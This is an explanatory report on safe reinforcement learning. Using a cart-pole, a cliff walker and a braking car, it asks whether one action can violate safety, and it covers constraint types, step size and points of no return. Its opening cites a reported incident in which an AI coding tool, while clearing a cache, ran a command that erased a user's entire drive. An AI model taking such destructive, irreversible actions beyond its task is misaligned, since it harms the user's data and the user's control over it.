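# Can a single action violate safety in reinforcement learning? Definitions, time-step size and delay

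## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of its own actions. The program chooses an action, something in the world changes, and it receives a numerical score for the result. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards choices with better scores. Because it acts through a series of separate decisions, making it safe requires asking whether a single decision can break a safety rule or whether it takes a sequence of them.

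Two kinds of accident suggest opposite answers to whether a single action can violate safety. In the first, a humanoid robot turns a little too fast. The next adjustment of its joints does not quite restore its balance, and the one after that starts from a worse posture. The robot falls within a few hundred milliseconds, although no single movement looked like a fall. In the second, one command does the damage. *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, records a user's report that on 27 November 2025 Google's coding tool Antigravity ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` while clearing a project's cache and erased his whole D: drive. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), and the user could not recover the files from the drive, though he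 had copies of most of them elsewhere.

The claim that robots fail by an accumulation of actions and software fails by single actions is unclear in two ways. "A single action" has no definite meaning until someone sets how often the system decides, and "fails by" can mean two different things. Clarifying both requires defining some terms.

### A cart, a pole and the standard terms

One teaching example can illustrate all the terms. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a straight track, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use this task in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where failure means the pole has passed a set angle or the cart has run off the track.

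The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here the control program. Everything outside it is the *environment*, including the cart's motor. The *state* is the information that matters for what happens next, here the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. An *action* is what the agent chooses at one decision point and cannot revise until the next, here a push to the left or right. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on the state, such as "push towards the side the pole leans to", and it may involve chance. The agent receives a *reward*, a single number, after each action, and its goal is to make the total as large as possible. For the pole, the reward can be −1 at a failure and 0 at all other times. An *episode* is one attempt, from the upright pole to the end of the run.

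Work on safety often adds a second number, the *cost*, which measures harm separately from reward. For example, the cost might be 1 for every step that the cart spends dangerously close to the end of the track. A designer can then set a limit on the cost instead of trading it against reward. The textbook chapter uses no separate cost and treats every penalty as a negative reward.

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent maximizes the expected value of the return

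G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. If the pole fails on step K, the return is −γ^(K−1), so that a later fall is a smaller loss and a pole that never falls gives a return of 0.

Together these pieces make up a *Markov decision process*, a set of states, actions and rewards in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Earlier events matter only to the extent that the state records them. The state therefore includes the pole's speed, because the angle alone does not show whether the pole is rising or falling.

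This report also uses two further quantities. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return that it can expect if it takes action a now, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from the next step on. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is the expected return lost by taking that one action. Both values depend on how the agent acts afterwards. One can assume that it continues with its usual policy, or that it acts as well as possible from the next step on; an asterisk (V*, Q*) marks the values under perfect later play. Which action gets the blame depends on which of these assumptions one makes.

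### How much behaviour is one action?

The formalism doesn't fix how long a step lasts. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an action can be the voltage applied to a robot's motor or the decision to go to graduate school. In one of its exercises, the reader chooses the level at which to define a driver's actions: muscle twitches, use of the pedals and steering wheel, torque on the tyres, or the choice of where to go.

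The time between two decisions, the time step δ, is usually a design choice too. Simulators have a built-in step, and in physical machines the hardware sets a minimum because, as *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) points out, cameras have a limited frame rate and motors don't respond instantly. Above the minimum, the designer can choose δ, usually through action repeat, also called frame skip. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tests its effect on simulated walking robots, where the simulator applies each action for several of its own time steps before the agent picks again. *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the same choice as δ = kδ₀, where k is a whole number and δ₀ is the base step, and explains that a smaller k allows more policies but the agent then needs more data to learn a good one.

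No value of δ suits every task. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) calls the time step a "frequently neglected design choice" and reports that swinging up a pole on a cart required short steps, while catching a ball in a cup worked only with very long ones. Step sizes also vary in practice. According to *ACERAC* (2021), a paper on learning with very short steps, common benchmarks run at 20 to 60 decisions per second and real robots at 200 to 500, sometimes 1,000. An action can last up to 50 milliseconds in these benchmarks and as little as 1 millisecond on a robot.

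The discount factor γ has to change with the time step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a discount of 0.5 per second, which becomes 0.5^0.03, or about 0.98 per step, for a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. A designer who shortens the step without changing γ makes the agent more short-sighted in real time, probably without meaning to.

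Suppose the agent pushes the cart to the right for one second. It makes one decision if δ = 1 second and ten identical decisions if δ = 0.1 seconds. The cart and the pole move the same way in both cases, and the only difference is that the faster agent had nine chances to do something else. Software has no natural δ either. The command that emptied the D: drive was one action because the tool issued it as one line, and a tool that deleted file by file would have spread the same loss over many actions.

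### The step in which it happens and the action that causes it

The question "Can a single action violate safety?" can mean either "Can a violation happen during one step?" or "Can one action cause a violation?" People often confuse the two. A fall or a deletion happens at some moment within a step, so a single step nearly always contains the violation, but the action chosen at that step may not have caused it.

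The cart illustrates this with simplified numbers. A steady push in either direction tilts the pole with an angular acceleration of 60 degrees per second squared. Gravity is ignored, the track is as long as necessary, and the pole fails at 12 degrees. The agent decides every 0.1 seconds. Starting with the pole upright and at rest, it repeats the same push. The pole leans 0.3 degrees after the first push and passes 12 degrees during the seventh.

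A different seventh push would not have prevented the failure. After six pushes the pole leans 10.8 degrees and is moving at 36 degrees per second, far too fast to stop within the 1.2 degrees that remain. After four pushes it leans only 4.8 degrees, and an immediate reversal would stop it at 9.6 degrees. After five, a reversal would stop it at 15 degrees, past the 12-degree limit. The fifth push therefore carries the pole past the point of no return, the boundary beyond which no later choice avoids the failure. The failure comes two pushes later.

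The optimal values are consistent with this. With γ = 0.9 per step, V* is 0 after four pushes, because perfect play from there keeps the pole up forever. A fifth push in the same direction has a Q* of −0.81, since the pole now fails two steps later whatever the agent does. From then on both possible pushes have the same Q*, so the seventh push, during which the pole fails, loses no value compared with the alternative. With δ = 1 second, the same motion contains only one action, which causes the failure and is also the step in which it occurs.

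*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) makes the same distinction in medicine. It defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever treatment follows, and the terminal state as the last observation of the patient.

Blaming the fifth push, however, assumes that the agent would have played perfectly afterwards. Researchers who look for the origin of failures in language-model agents (programs in which a language model acts through tools over many steps) make different assumptions about the later actions. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions so that they are correct as well, turns failure into success. If there are several such errors, they blame the earliest. If every push of the cart counts as a mistake,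 each of the first five is decisive by this definition, and the blame goes to the first, when the pole had barely moved and could still be saved. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) also corrects one action but then lets the agents continue under their old policies. A controller that always pushes right will still drop the pole after one corrected push, so its run has no decisive step. The failure can therefore be blamed on the first of the seven pushes, the fifth or none of them, depending on what one assumes about the later actions.

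Papers differ on whether the origin of a failure is the same as its decisive error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) follows Zhang and colleagues and treats them as the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure, and warns that this may not be the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how much individual steps reduced an agent's chance of success. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent that was trying to fix software bugs, restarted the agent many times from intermediate points of each run, and counted how often it went on to succeed. That success rate is V under the agent's own policy, and in a deterministic environment its drop across a step equals V − Q for the action taken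 there. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the loss was spread over many steps. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and 81% of the time the action there only read something. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none in 32.

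The point of no return followed the largest drop by a median of six steps. Shen and colleagues use that phrase in a weaker sense than the one above, to mean that from there on this agent's chance of success is at most 15%, with 95% confidence at each measured point. A better agent might still have saved the run. The exact location of the largest drop is also uncertain, since the full procedure found the right step in only 28% of simulated repetitions. And failing to fix a bug is not the same as violating safety. Even so, the gap between cause and visible failure seems large enough to mislead a reader of the record. When four language models marked the first mistake in the same transcripts, 7 of their 162 labels fell on the step with the largest drop. The models tended to mark the step where a wrong idea was stated or acted on, which is where the evidence appears.

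### Three questions

To ask whether one action can violate safety in a particular system, one has to settle three things about it.

Whether an action violates safety depends on how a violation is defined. For the cart, a violation was an angle of 12 degrees at any moment. Under a rule that allowed a certain number of falls per day, the same push might not count as a violation.

How much one step can change depends on the time-step size δ and the state. From rest, a push of 0.1 seconds moves the pole by 0.3 degrees, while a push of one second moves it well past 12 degrees. After four pushes in the wrong direction, another 0.1-second push is enough to lose control of the pole.

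The response delay is the time from an event to the first corrective action that takes effect, and the delay tolerance is the longest response delay at which the violation can still be avoided. Measured from the start of the wrong push, the cart's delay tolerance is about 0.45 seconds. The usual formalism, the Markov decision process, tends to hide this quantity. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that it suits turn-based problems such as board games, but is a poor fit for problems in which the state keeps changing while the agent selects an action. For example, a pole keeps falling while the controller computes its next push. A disk doesn't change between commands, but once the files have been deleted, sending the next command sooner may not help.

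## A walker beside a cliff: what each definition of safety says about one step

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning mean several things by "violation". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists seven notions of safety and warns against treating them as one concept. The differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

A walker follows a path along a cliff for ten steps and chooses a lane before each one. The far lane is safe. In the near lane, the wind blows the walker off the cliff with probability 0.1 per step, regardless of earlier steps, and a fall ends the walk. A walker who hasn't fallen can choose either lane for the next step. The near lane is a short cut, so each step there earns a reward of 1, while each step in the far lane earns 0.

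A designer could try to keep the walker on the path with a large negative reward for falling, but Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that the designer then doesn't know how likely a fall is. The penalty also can't limit the walker to a chosen number of near-lane steps. Each near-lane step gains 1 and risks the penalty K with probability 0.1, so the best policy uses the near lane on every step if K is below 10 and never if K is above 10. No value of K makes two near-lane steps the only best plan, but a separate limit on harm can.

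### A budget for the average

The most common limit of this kind is a budget for the expected total cost:

E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of successive steps, and d is the budget. The agent maximizes its reward among the policies that meet the limit. A Markov decision process with such limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) traces it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject.

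Suppose each near-lane step costs 1, the budget is 2, and γ = 1 because the walk is short. The expected cost of a plan is slightly lower than its number of near-lane steps, because a walker that has fallen incurs no further cost. A plan with two near-lane steps has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and a plan with three has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The third step takes the plan over the budget whether we count steps or use the expected cost.

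Strictly, though, the policy violates this constraint, not the step, because a policy's expected cost is fixed before the walker sets off. If the walker always takes two near-lane steps and adds a third one time in ten, its expected cost is 1.981, which is within the budget. The policy still satisfies the constraint on walks where the walker takes the third step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about its own definition of safety, which limits the expected cost but does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

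The average is also taken over starting points, so *Safe Score Matching* (2026) rejects it in favour of a rule for every step. If half of all walks start inland, where there is no cliff, the other half can include four near-lane steps each. The overall average is only 1.72, although 34% of the walkers who start at the cliff fall off it.

A stricter version of the budget applies to every run:

P(c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ≤ d) = 1

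Under this rule, a third near-lane step is always a violation, even if the walker takes it only occasionally. The first two steps are permissible, even if one of them ends in a fall, because the cost measures time spent near the edge, not falls.

With that choice of cost, a walker can meet the budget by falling early. Suppose the wind were much stronger and blew the walker off with probability 0.5 per step. A walker that always used the near lane would fall on 999 of 1,000 walks, but its expected cost would be just under 2 because it would rarely survive long enough to accumulate more.

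### A limit on the chance of a fall

The designer can instead limit the probability that a violation ever happens, which researchers call a *chance constraint*:

P(the walker falls at any step) ≤ ε

The probability of a fall is 0.1 after one near-lane step, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 after two, and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 after three. If ε = 0.25 is the limit on this probability, the walker can take two near-lane steps but not three.

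For the walker, this rule is the budget rule with a different cost. Geibel and Wysotzki prove that the probability of ever entering an error state equals the expected total cost if entering an error state costs 1 and ends the run. Each near-lane step carries a 0.1 risk of a fall, so the probability of a fall is 0.1 times the expected number of near-lane steps (0.19 for 1.9 steps and 0.271 for 2.71). A budget of 2 near-lane steps is therefore a chance constraint with ε = 0.2, as long as the designer is right about the strength of the wind.

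The two rules can give different results when the chance constraint applies to the total cost of a run. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that this total exceeds a threshold, because a policy with a small expected cost can still have a considerable probability of unsafe runs. For example, a walker could choose one lane at the start for the whole walk, taking the near lane with probability 0.2 and the far lane otherwise. Its expected cost is 1.3, well within the budget of 2, but on 16% of its walks it takes a third near-lane step and its total cost exceeds 2.

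According to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, chance constraints are substantially harder to solve than limits on expected cost, partly because a small error in the agent's model of the world can change whether a policy meets the threshold. If the wind's true probability is 0.135 instead of 0.1, two near-lane steps carry a risk of 0.252 and no longer meet the limit of ε = 0.25.

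The result also depends on when the probability is calculated. The third near-lane step has a risk of only 0.1 for a walker that has survived the first two. If the walker restarted the calculation at every step, one more near-lane step would always be within the limit of 0.25, so it would spend all ten steps in the near lane and fall on 65% of its walks. The third step fails only if the calculation starts at the beginning of the walk and so includes the risk of the first two steps.

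### Rules that allow no exceptions

Now let ε be zero, so that the walker must avoid a fall with probability one. The first near-lane step is already forbidden, because its risk of 0.1 is greater than zero. A single such action is enough to make a policy unsafe, even if the wind does not blow.

A *state-wise constraint* sets a limit for every step separately:

c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w for every step t

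The cost depends on the state, the action and the next state, and w is the maximum cost allowed at any one step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many critical real-world constraints have this form. One of their examples is a robot that holds a glass and may release it only over a stable surface. Whether a release is safe depends on where the glass is at that moment, regardless of how safe earlier releases were.

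For the walker, let the cost be 1 for going over the edge and 0 otherwise, with w = 0. In a finished walk, the only step that breaks the rule is the one in which the walker falls. A near-lane step is within the rule if the wind didn't blow the walker over the edge. The test for a policy is stricter. In the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, every transition the policy can produce must respect the limit, so a policy with even one near-lane step fails. The state-wise rule can therefore identify either the step in which a violation happens or the action that makes one possible, depending on whether it is applied to a finished walk or a policy.

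The answers also depend on what the designer assigns a cost to. If standing in the near lane itself has a cost of 1, every step there is a violation, even when there is no wind.

A limit on every step can still allow a high risk over the whole walk. One of the forms that Wachi and colleagues review limits the expected cost of each step, E[cₜ] ≤ wₜ. If a fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 at every step, a walker that never leaves the near lane satisfies the constraint. Its probability of falling is 0.1 on the first step, 0.09 on the second and 0.081 on the third, and it keeps shrinking because the walker is less and less likely to still be on the path. Over ten steps, the walker has a 65% chance of falling. That risk would stay within 0.25 only if the wind had at most a 2.8% chance of blowing the walker off at each step.

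Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, constrain the worst moment of a run:

E[max over t of γᵗg(sₜ)] ≤ 0

The function g is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. On safe ground, for example, g could be minus the walker's distance from the edge in metres. The maximum matters because, in a sum, many steps far from the edge could offset one step beyond it.

The last kind of rule concerns states from which the walker can still be safe. Vaskov and colleagues define the *viability kernel*, the set of recoverable states, as

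{s : for every course of chance events, some later actions keep g ≤ 0 at all times}

Every point on the path is recoverable, since the walker can take the far lane from the next step on. The walker leaves the recoverable states only by falling, so a fall breaks the rule "stay within the recoverable states" and the rule against falling in the same step. The near-lane step is a fatal action with probability 0.1. If the wind instead knocked the walker onto a slope, and the walker slid for three steps before going over, it would leave the recoverable states at the gust and break the rule against falling three steps later. With moving objects such as a car, the difficulty usually comes from this delay.

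### When no policy can comply

Suppose a gust can also reach the far lane and blow the walker off with probability 0.001. Then no policy has probability one of avoiding a fall, and no state on the path is recoverable in the strict sense. An absolute rule now forbids everything, so it no longer helps the walker choose between the lanes. Geibel and Wysotzki consider it impossible in general to avoid error states completely, so they put a threshold on the risk.

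Vaskov and colleagues note that many algorithms raise the penalty for violations during training until the violations stop. If some violations are unavoidable, the penalty keeps growing and destabilizes learning. They instead compare the agent with a safe default policy under the same chance events, and count a violation only to the extent that the default would have done better. With the far lane as the default, the walker is responsible for a fall unless the gust would also have carried it off from the far lane.

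A comparison of this kind can also apply to one action at a time. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that an action harms someone at a given step if the outcome is strictly worse than it would have been under an alternative action. The *harm rate* is the probability that this happens:

P(Yₜ(a) < Yₜ(a′) | the present state)

Yₜ(a) is the outcome of action a at step t, and a′ is the alternative action. In the paper's made-up example, four patients each receive two treatments, and each treatment is either surgery or medication. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the treatments do harm. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29, and only a quarter of the treatments do harm.

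By this definition, a single action can always be a violation. The walker's near-lane step has a harm rate of 0.1 if a fall counts as worse than a slow step, however many near-lane steps came before it. One limit is that nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so Li and colleagues have to assume how the two are correlated and recommend trying a range of values. Another is that the definition counts only the immediate outcome, so the cart's fifth push, which made the pole's fall unavoidable two pushes before it happened, would have a harm rate of zero.

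### Which rules translate into which

Wachi and colleagues ask when one form of constraint can replace another. Two forms are equivalent if they allow exactly the same policies. One is a *conservative approximation* of the other if it allows only policies that the other allows, though it may rule out some of them.

The translation that bears most directly on single steps turns a budget for a whole run into a limit for each step. The agent keeps track of the budget that remains, b:

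b₁ = d, bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ

If costs are never negative, the run stays within its budget exactly when each step costs no more than what remains. The walker has 2 left before its first near-lane step, 1 before its second and 0 before its third, which costs 1 and so exceeds the budget. A run that exceeds its budget always does so at one identifiable step, but that step may be no worse than the earlier ones. Here all three near-lane steps carry the same risk and cost, and the third is the violation only because it comes after the other two.

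For a budget that must hold in every run, this translation works well, provided that the state includes the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues claim the same equivalence for a budget on the average, but that claim is weaker than it looks, because the limit for each step is then the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy itself. No fixed list of limits could replace the average budget. A walker may take its two near-lane steps anywhere on the path, so the limit would have to be at least 1 on each of the ten steps, and a walker that always used the near lane would also meet those limits.

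A chance constraint has a conservative approximation in terms of expected cost. The probability that at least one violation happens is never greater than the expected number of violations:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations]

At the cliff, the expected number of falls equals the probability of at least one fall, because the walker can fall only once. If the cliff were a ditch that the walker could climb out of and continue, three near-lane steps would bring 0.3 falls on average, while the probability of at least one fall would still be 0.271. With a limit of 0.28, the chance constraint would allow all three steps, but the expected-cost constraint would allow only two.

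*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that discounting weakens this guarantee. The paper trains a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the goal is to keep the probability of leaving a safe set during a run at or below ε. With γ = 1, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below ε is enough. A γ below 1 worked better in the experiments, but it gives later violations less weight, and the guaranteed limit rises from ε to κε, where κ is the average of 1, 1/γ, 1/γ² and so on over the steps of the run. For ten steps and γ = 0.9, κ is about 1.68, so a designer who asks for a limit of 0.25 gets a guarantee of only 0.42. A tighter bound on unsafe steps restores the original limit but makes the constraint more conservative.

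A state-wise limit can also imply a cumulative one. If no step has a cost above w, the discounted total is at most w(1 + γ + γ² + …) = w/(1 − γ). *MDPO* (2026), a paper on dexterous robots, uses this to show that the state-wise rule guarantees the cumulative rule if w is at most (1 − γ)d. This condition can be restrictive. With γ = 0.9 and a budget d of 2, w must be no more than 0.2. A near-lane step has a cost of 1, so the walker could never use the near lane.

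Most of these distinctions disappear when the budget is zero. If costs can't be negative, their average is zero only if they are zero in every run, except for runs with a total probability of zero. The average budget, the chance constraint and the state-wise rule then allow the same policies. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses this link to define a hard constraint as a constrained Markov decision process whose expected cost must stay at zero.

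### How the steps share the risk

Three near-lane steps carry a total risk of 0.271. Each adds the probability that the walker is still on the path multiplied by 0.1:

0.271 = 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081

This is an instance of a general identity, the *performance difference lemma*. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, as one of its first sources. It compares a policy π with a reference policy μ. Let p^μ(s) be the probability of a fall from state s under μ, and q^μ(s, a) the same probability if the walker takes action a first and follows μ afterwards. The state includes the number of steps left. Then

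p^π(s₁) − p^μ(s₁) = Σₜ E_π[q^μ(sₜ, aₜ) − p^μ(sₜ)]

The left side is the excess risk of π over μ. Each term on the right is the risk that one action adds, averaged over the states that π leads to. The proof uses the fact that q^μ(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of p^μ in the next state, so each term is the expected change in p^μ over one step. When these changes are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. The last value is 1 if the walker fell and 0 if it didn't, so its average is the risk of π.

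The same holds for returns. In the discounted form, the difference in value between policies π and μ is the expected discounted sum of Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s) over the steps that π takes. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves this by the same kind of cancellation. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) extends the identity to processes that depend on the whole history, not just the present state.

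With the far lane as the reference, p^μ is zero everywhere on the path, q^μ is 0.1 for a near-lane step, and the three shares are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The first step has the largest share because the walker is certain to reach it.

The shares change if the reference is to take all three steps in the near lane. Each step's share is then the risk the walker avoids by switching that step to the far lane. Switching the first step lowers the risk from 0.271 to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081. Switching the second step then removes 0.09, and switching the third removes 0.1. The total is the same, but now the last step has the largest share. The first near-lane step adds 0.1 to the risk if the later steps are safe but only 0.081 if they are risky, because the walker may fall later anyway. One action's share of the risk therefore depends on what one assumes about the other actions, as with the blame for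 the falling pole.

The identity always divides the risk among single actions, but each action's share may be tiny. If the excess risk is 0.271 over three steps, at least one step must contribute 0.09 or more. Over a thousand steps, no step has to contribute more than about 0.0003. If the risk is spread that evenly, a rule that flags only actions with a noticeable risk would flag nothing, even though the total is the same.

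### Is an average good enough?

Constraints on average cost suit costs that are tolerable when rare. *SB-TRPO* (2025) agrees, although it argues for hard constraints. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft constraints where a limit expresses a preference or the agent can recover from a breach, such as going slightly too fast. Averages are also convenient because an expected cost has the same mathematical form as an expected reward, and many well-known algorithms depend on that. Stricter rules also usually reduce performance, according to Wachi and colleagues.

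*SB-TRPO* argues that a positive budget is the wrong target when any cost means a catastrophe. For the walker, a budget of two near-lane steps allows a fall on up to one walk in five.

A defender of averages could reply that this only shows the budget was too large. If a fall costs 1 and the budget is 0.001, the average constraint permits at most one fall in a thousand walks, as would a chance constraint with ε = 0.001. The reply seems right about the definitions, but whether that rate is acceptable, and whether anyone can check it, remain in dispute. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an expected cost can only be estimated from a finite number of runs. It would take about 3,000 walks without a fall to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand.

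*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) raises a separate objection, that an expected total treats a few severe events like many mild ones. It proposes measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps as a share of the length of the run. In one of its tests, the SAC-Lag algorithm finished training with an average cost of 3.3, against 9.4 and 7.0 for two other algorithms, but had longer unsafe series than either throughout training. The results come from only three repetitions. The measure suits harms that grow with exposure, such as time spent in a forbidden zone, but it would be badly misleading for the walker, because a fall would count as a series of only one unsafe step.

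Whether a step violates safety also depends on when the rule applies. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that are safe only after training from methods that must be safe throughout it. The first kind may be enough in a simulator, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* suggests combining soft constraints during training with a hard filter on the agent's actions once it is deployed. On a real cliff, the walker can't learn the strength of the wind by trial without risking a fall on its first step in the near lane. Methods that guarantee safety during training therefore need to start with either considerable prior knowledge of the environment or a policy that is already safe, according to Zhao and colleagues.

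## A car approaching an obstacle: how step length moves the point of no return

A moving car cannot stop at once, so a crash can become certain well before it happens. Take a car on a straight road with a fixed obstacle ahead and no room to swerve. It drives at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at b = 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of v²/(2b) = 25 m. If the obstacle is d metres away, the safety margin is

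m = d − v²/(2b)

The driver can still stop in time until m falls below zero, after which even full braking ends in a crash, so m = 0 is the point of no return. The driver can also coast, or accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s². The figures for this car come from the equations of motion, not from a paper.

### What one step uses up

Suppose the driver accelerates for one step and brakes fully from then on. The step brings the car closer to the obstacle and also makes it faster, which lengthens the stopping distance. Together these use up a margin of

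vδ + aδ²/2 + ((v + aδ)² − v²)/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered during the step, and the last is the increase in stopping distance. The sum simplifies to (1 + a/b) times the distance covered. Acceleration at 2 m/s² therefore uses 1.25 m of margin for every metre travelled, and coasting uses 1 m. Full braking uses none, so the margin never grows while the car rolls forward.

| Time step δ | Margin used by one step of acceleration | Distances at which that step is fatal |
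|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 26.25 m | 25 to 51.25 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.51 m | 25 to 27.51 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.25 m | 25 to 25.25 m |

Making the time step one tenth as long makes the layer of states in which a single action can be fatal about one tenth as thick. A driver who accelerates for one second from 50 m away can no longer stop in time in all three cases. That second is a single fatal action when δ = 1 s, but when δ = 0.1 s it is ten actions and only the tenth is fatal, because the driver could still have stopped after each of the first nine.

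No step is short enough to remove the layer altogether. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a margin of one millimetre uses up that margin by coasting for 0.05 milliseconds.

Shorter steps make the car more tolerant of errors that come and go between decisions. From 28 m away, with a margin of 3 m, a crash takes one wrong step of 1 s, two of 0.1 s or twelve of 0.01 s. Shorter steps probably help much less when the camera fails to recognise the obstacle, because a camera that misses it in one image is likely to miss it in the next eleven.

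### Every avoidable crash has one fatal step

Suppose the car starts 100 m from the obstacle, with a margin of 75 m, and the driver accelerates all the way. The car hits the obstacle after 4.14 seconds, but it passes the point of no return after 2.65 seconds. With δ = 0.1 s, the fatal action is the 27th and the crash comes during the 42nd. With δ = 0.01 s, the fatal action is the 265th and the crash comes during the 415th.

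In a deterministic system, every crash that was avoidable at the start has exactly one such step. The first state is recoverable and the last is not, so at least one step must lead from a recoverable state to an irrecoverable one. This can't happen twice, because the car would have to return to a recoverable state in between. If it could return, the driver could still avoid the crash, so the state it returned from would have been recoverable too.

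*When to Ask for Help* (2022) penalizes a learning agent for entering irreversible states and uses binary search to find where they begin in a run. The search needs to check only a few states because the run crosses into irreversible states only once. For the 415 steps of the car's run, nine checks would be enough.

The fatal step may be no worse than the steps around it, as with the walker's third near-lane step. At δ = 0.1 s, the 26th step uses 3.14 m of margin and the 27th uses 3.16 m. The first 26 steps use 73.45 m of the 75 m available, so the 27th is fatal mainly because only 1.55 m is left.

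Later actions still affect how severe the crash is. A driver who brakes fully right after the 27th step hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s, while one who keeps accelerating hits it at 28 m/s. The braking car has about 3% of the accelerating car's kinetic energy at impact.

### Three definitions of the boundary

The recoverable states in the example are the pairs of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/(2b). The boundary is 6.25 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and 56.25 m at 30 m/s. Together these states form the viability kernel. Vaskov and colleagues take this term from viability theory, which Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre set out in a 2011 book.

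Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide states more finely. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, so "fatal" refers to the violation itself. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never follows, and an action is supercritical if it may lead to such a state. This section's fatal action is their supercritical action. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one fatal or supercritical action. All other states are safe. At 20 m/s with δ = 1 s, the car's state is supercritical when the obstacle is less than 25 m away, critical from 25 m to 51.25 m, and safe at greater distances. Changing δ moves only the boundary between critical and safe.

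The two definitions differ when chance is involved. The viability kernel allows a different set of actions for each course of events, while Hans and colleagues require one policy that works for all of them. Suppose a deer will jump left or right, and the driver must swerve before seeing which. For each jump there is a swerve that avoids the deer, so the state is in the viability kernel. But no policy can guarantee safety, so the state is also supercritical. A car can also escape a supercritical state by luck, such as when the deer runs back into the forest. The rule of exactly one crossing therefore holds only when chance plays no part.

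Hans and colleagues use a simplified gas turbine as their test case. More fuel gives more power, but above a fuel level of 0.5 it also makes a damaging hum grow at every step. The controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. If it starts at a fuel level of 0.5 with a hum of 0.1 and keeps adding fuel, their equations give a hum of 0.98 at a level of 0.85, which is still recoverable. The next increase, to 0.90, is fatal in the sense used here, although the reward at that point is still 3.1, far above the threshold of −1. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step after that, the hum keeps growing, and the fourth cut brings a reward of about −2.

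A fatal action can therefore earn a high reward, and a controller that watches only the present reward will miss it. Hans and colleagues instead compute the worst reward still to come:

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R, max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′)]

R is the reward for moving from s to the next state s′. The maximum corresponds to the best later actions, and the minimum over s′ to the worst possible next state. An action can be followed safely only if its Q_min is at or above the threshold. In the two experiments, exploration with a backup controller covered large parts of the state space without a fatal transition. The backup controller was designed to return the turbine to states already known to be safe.

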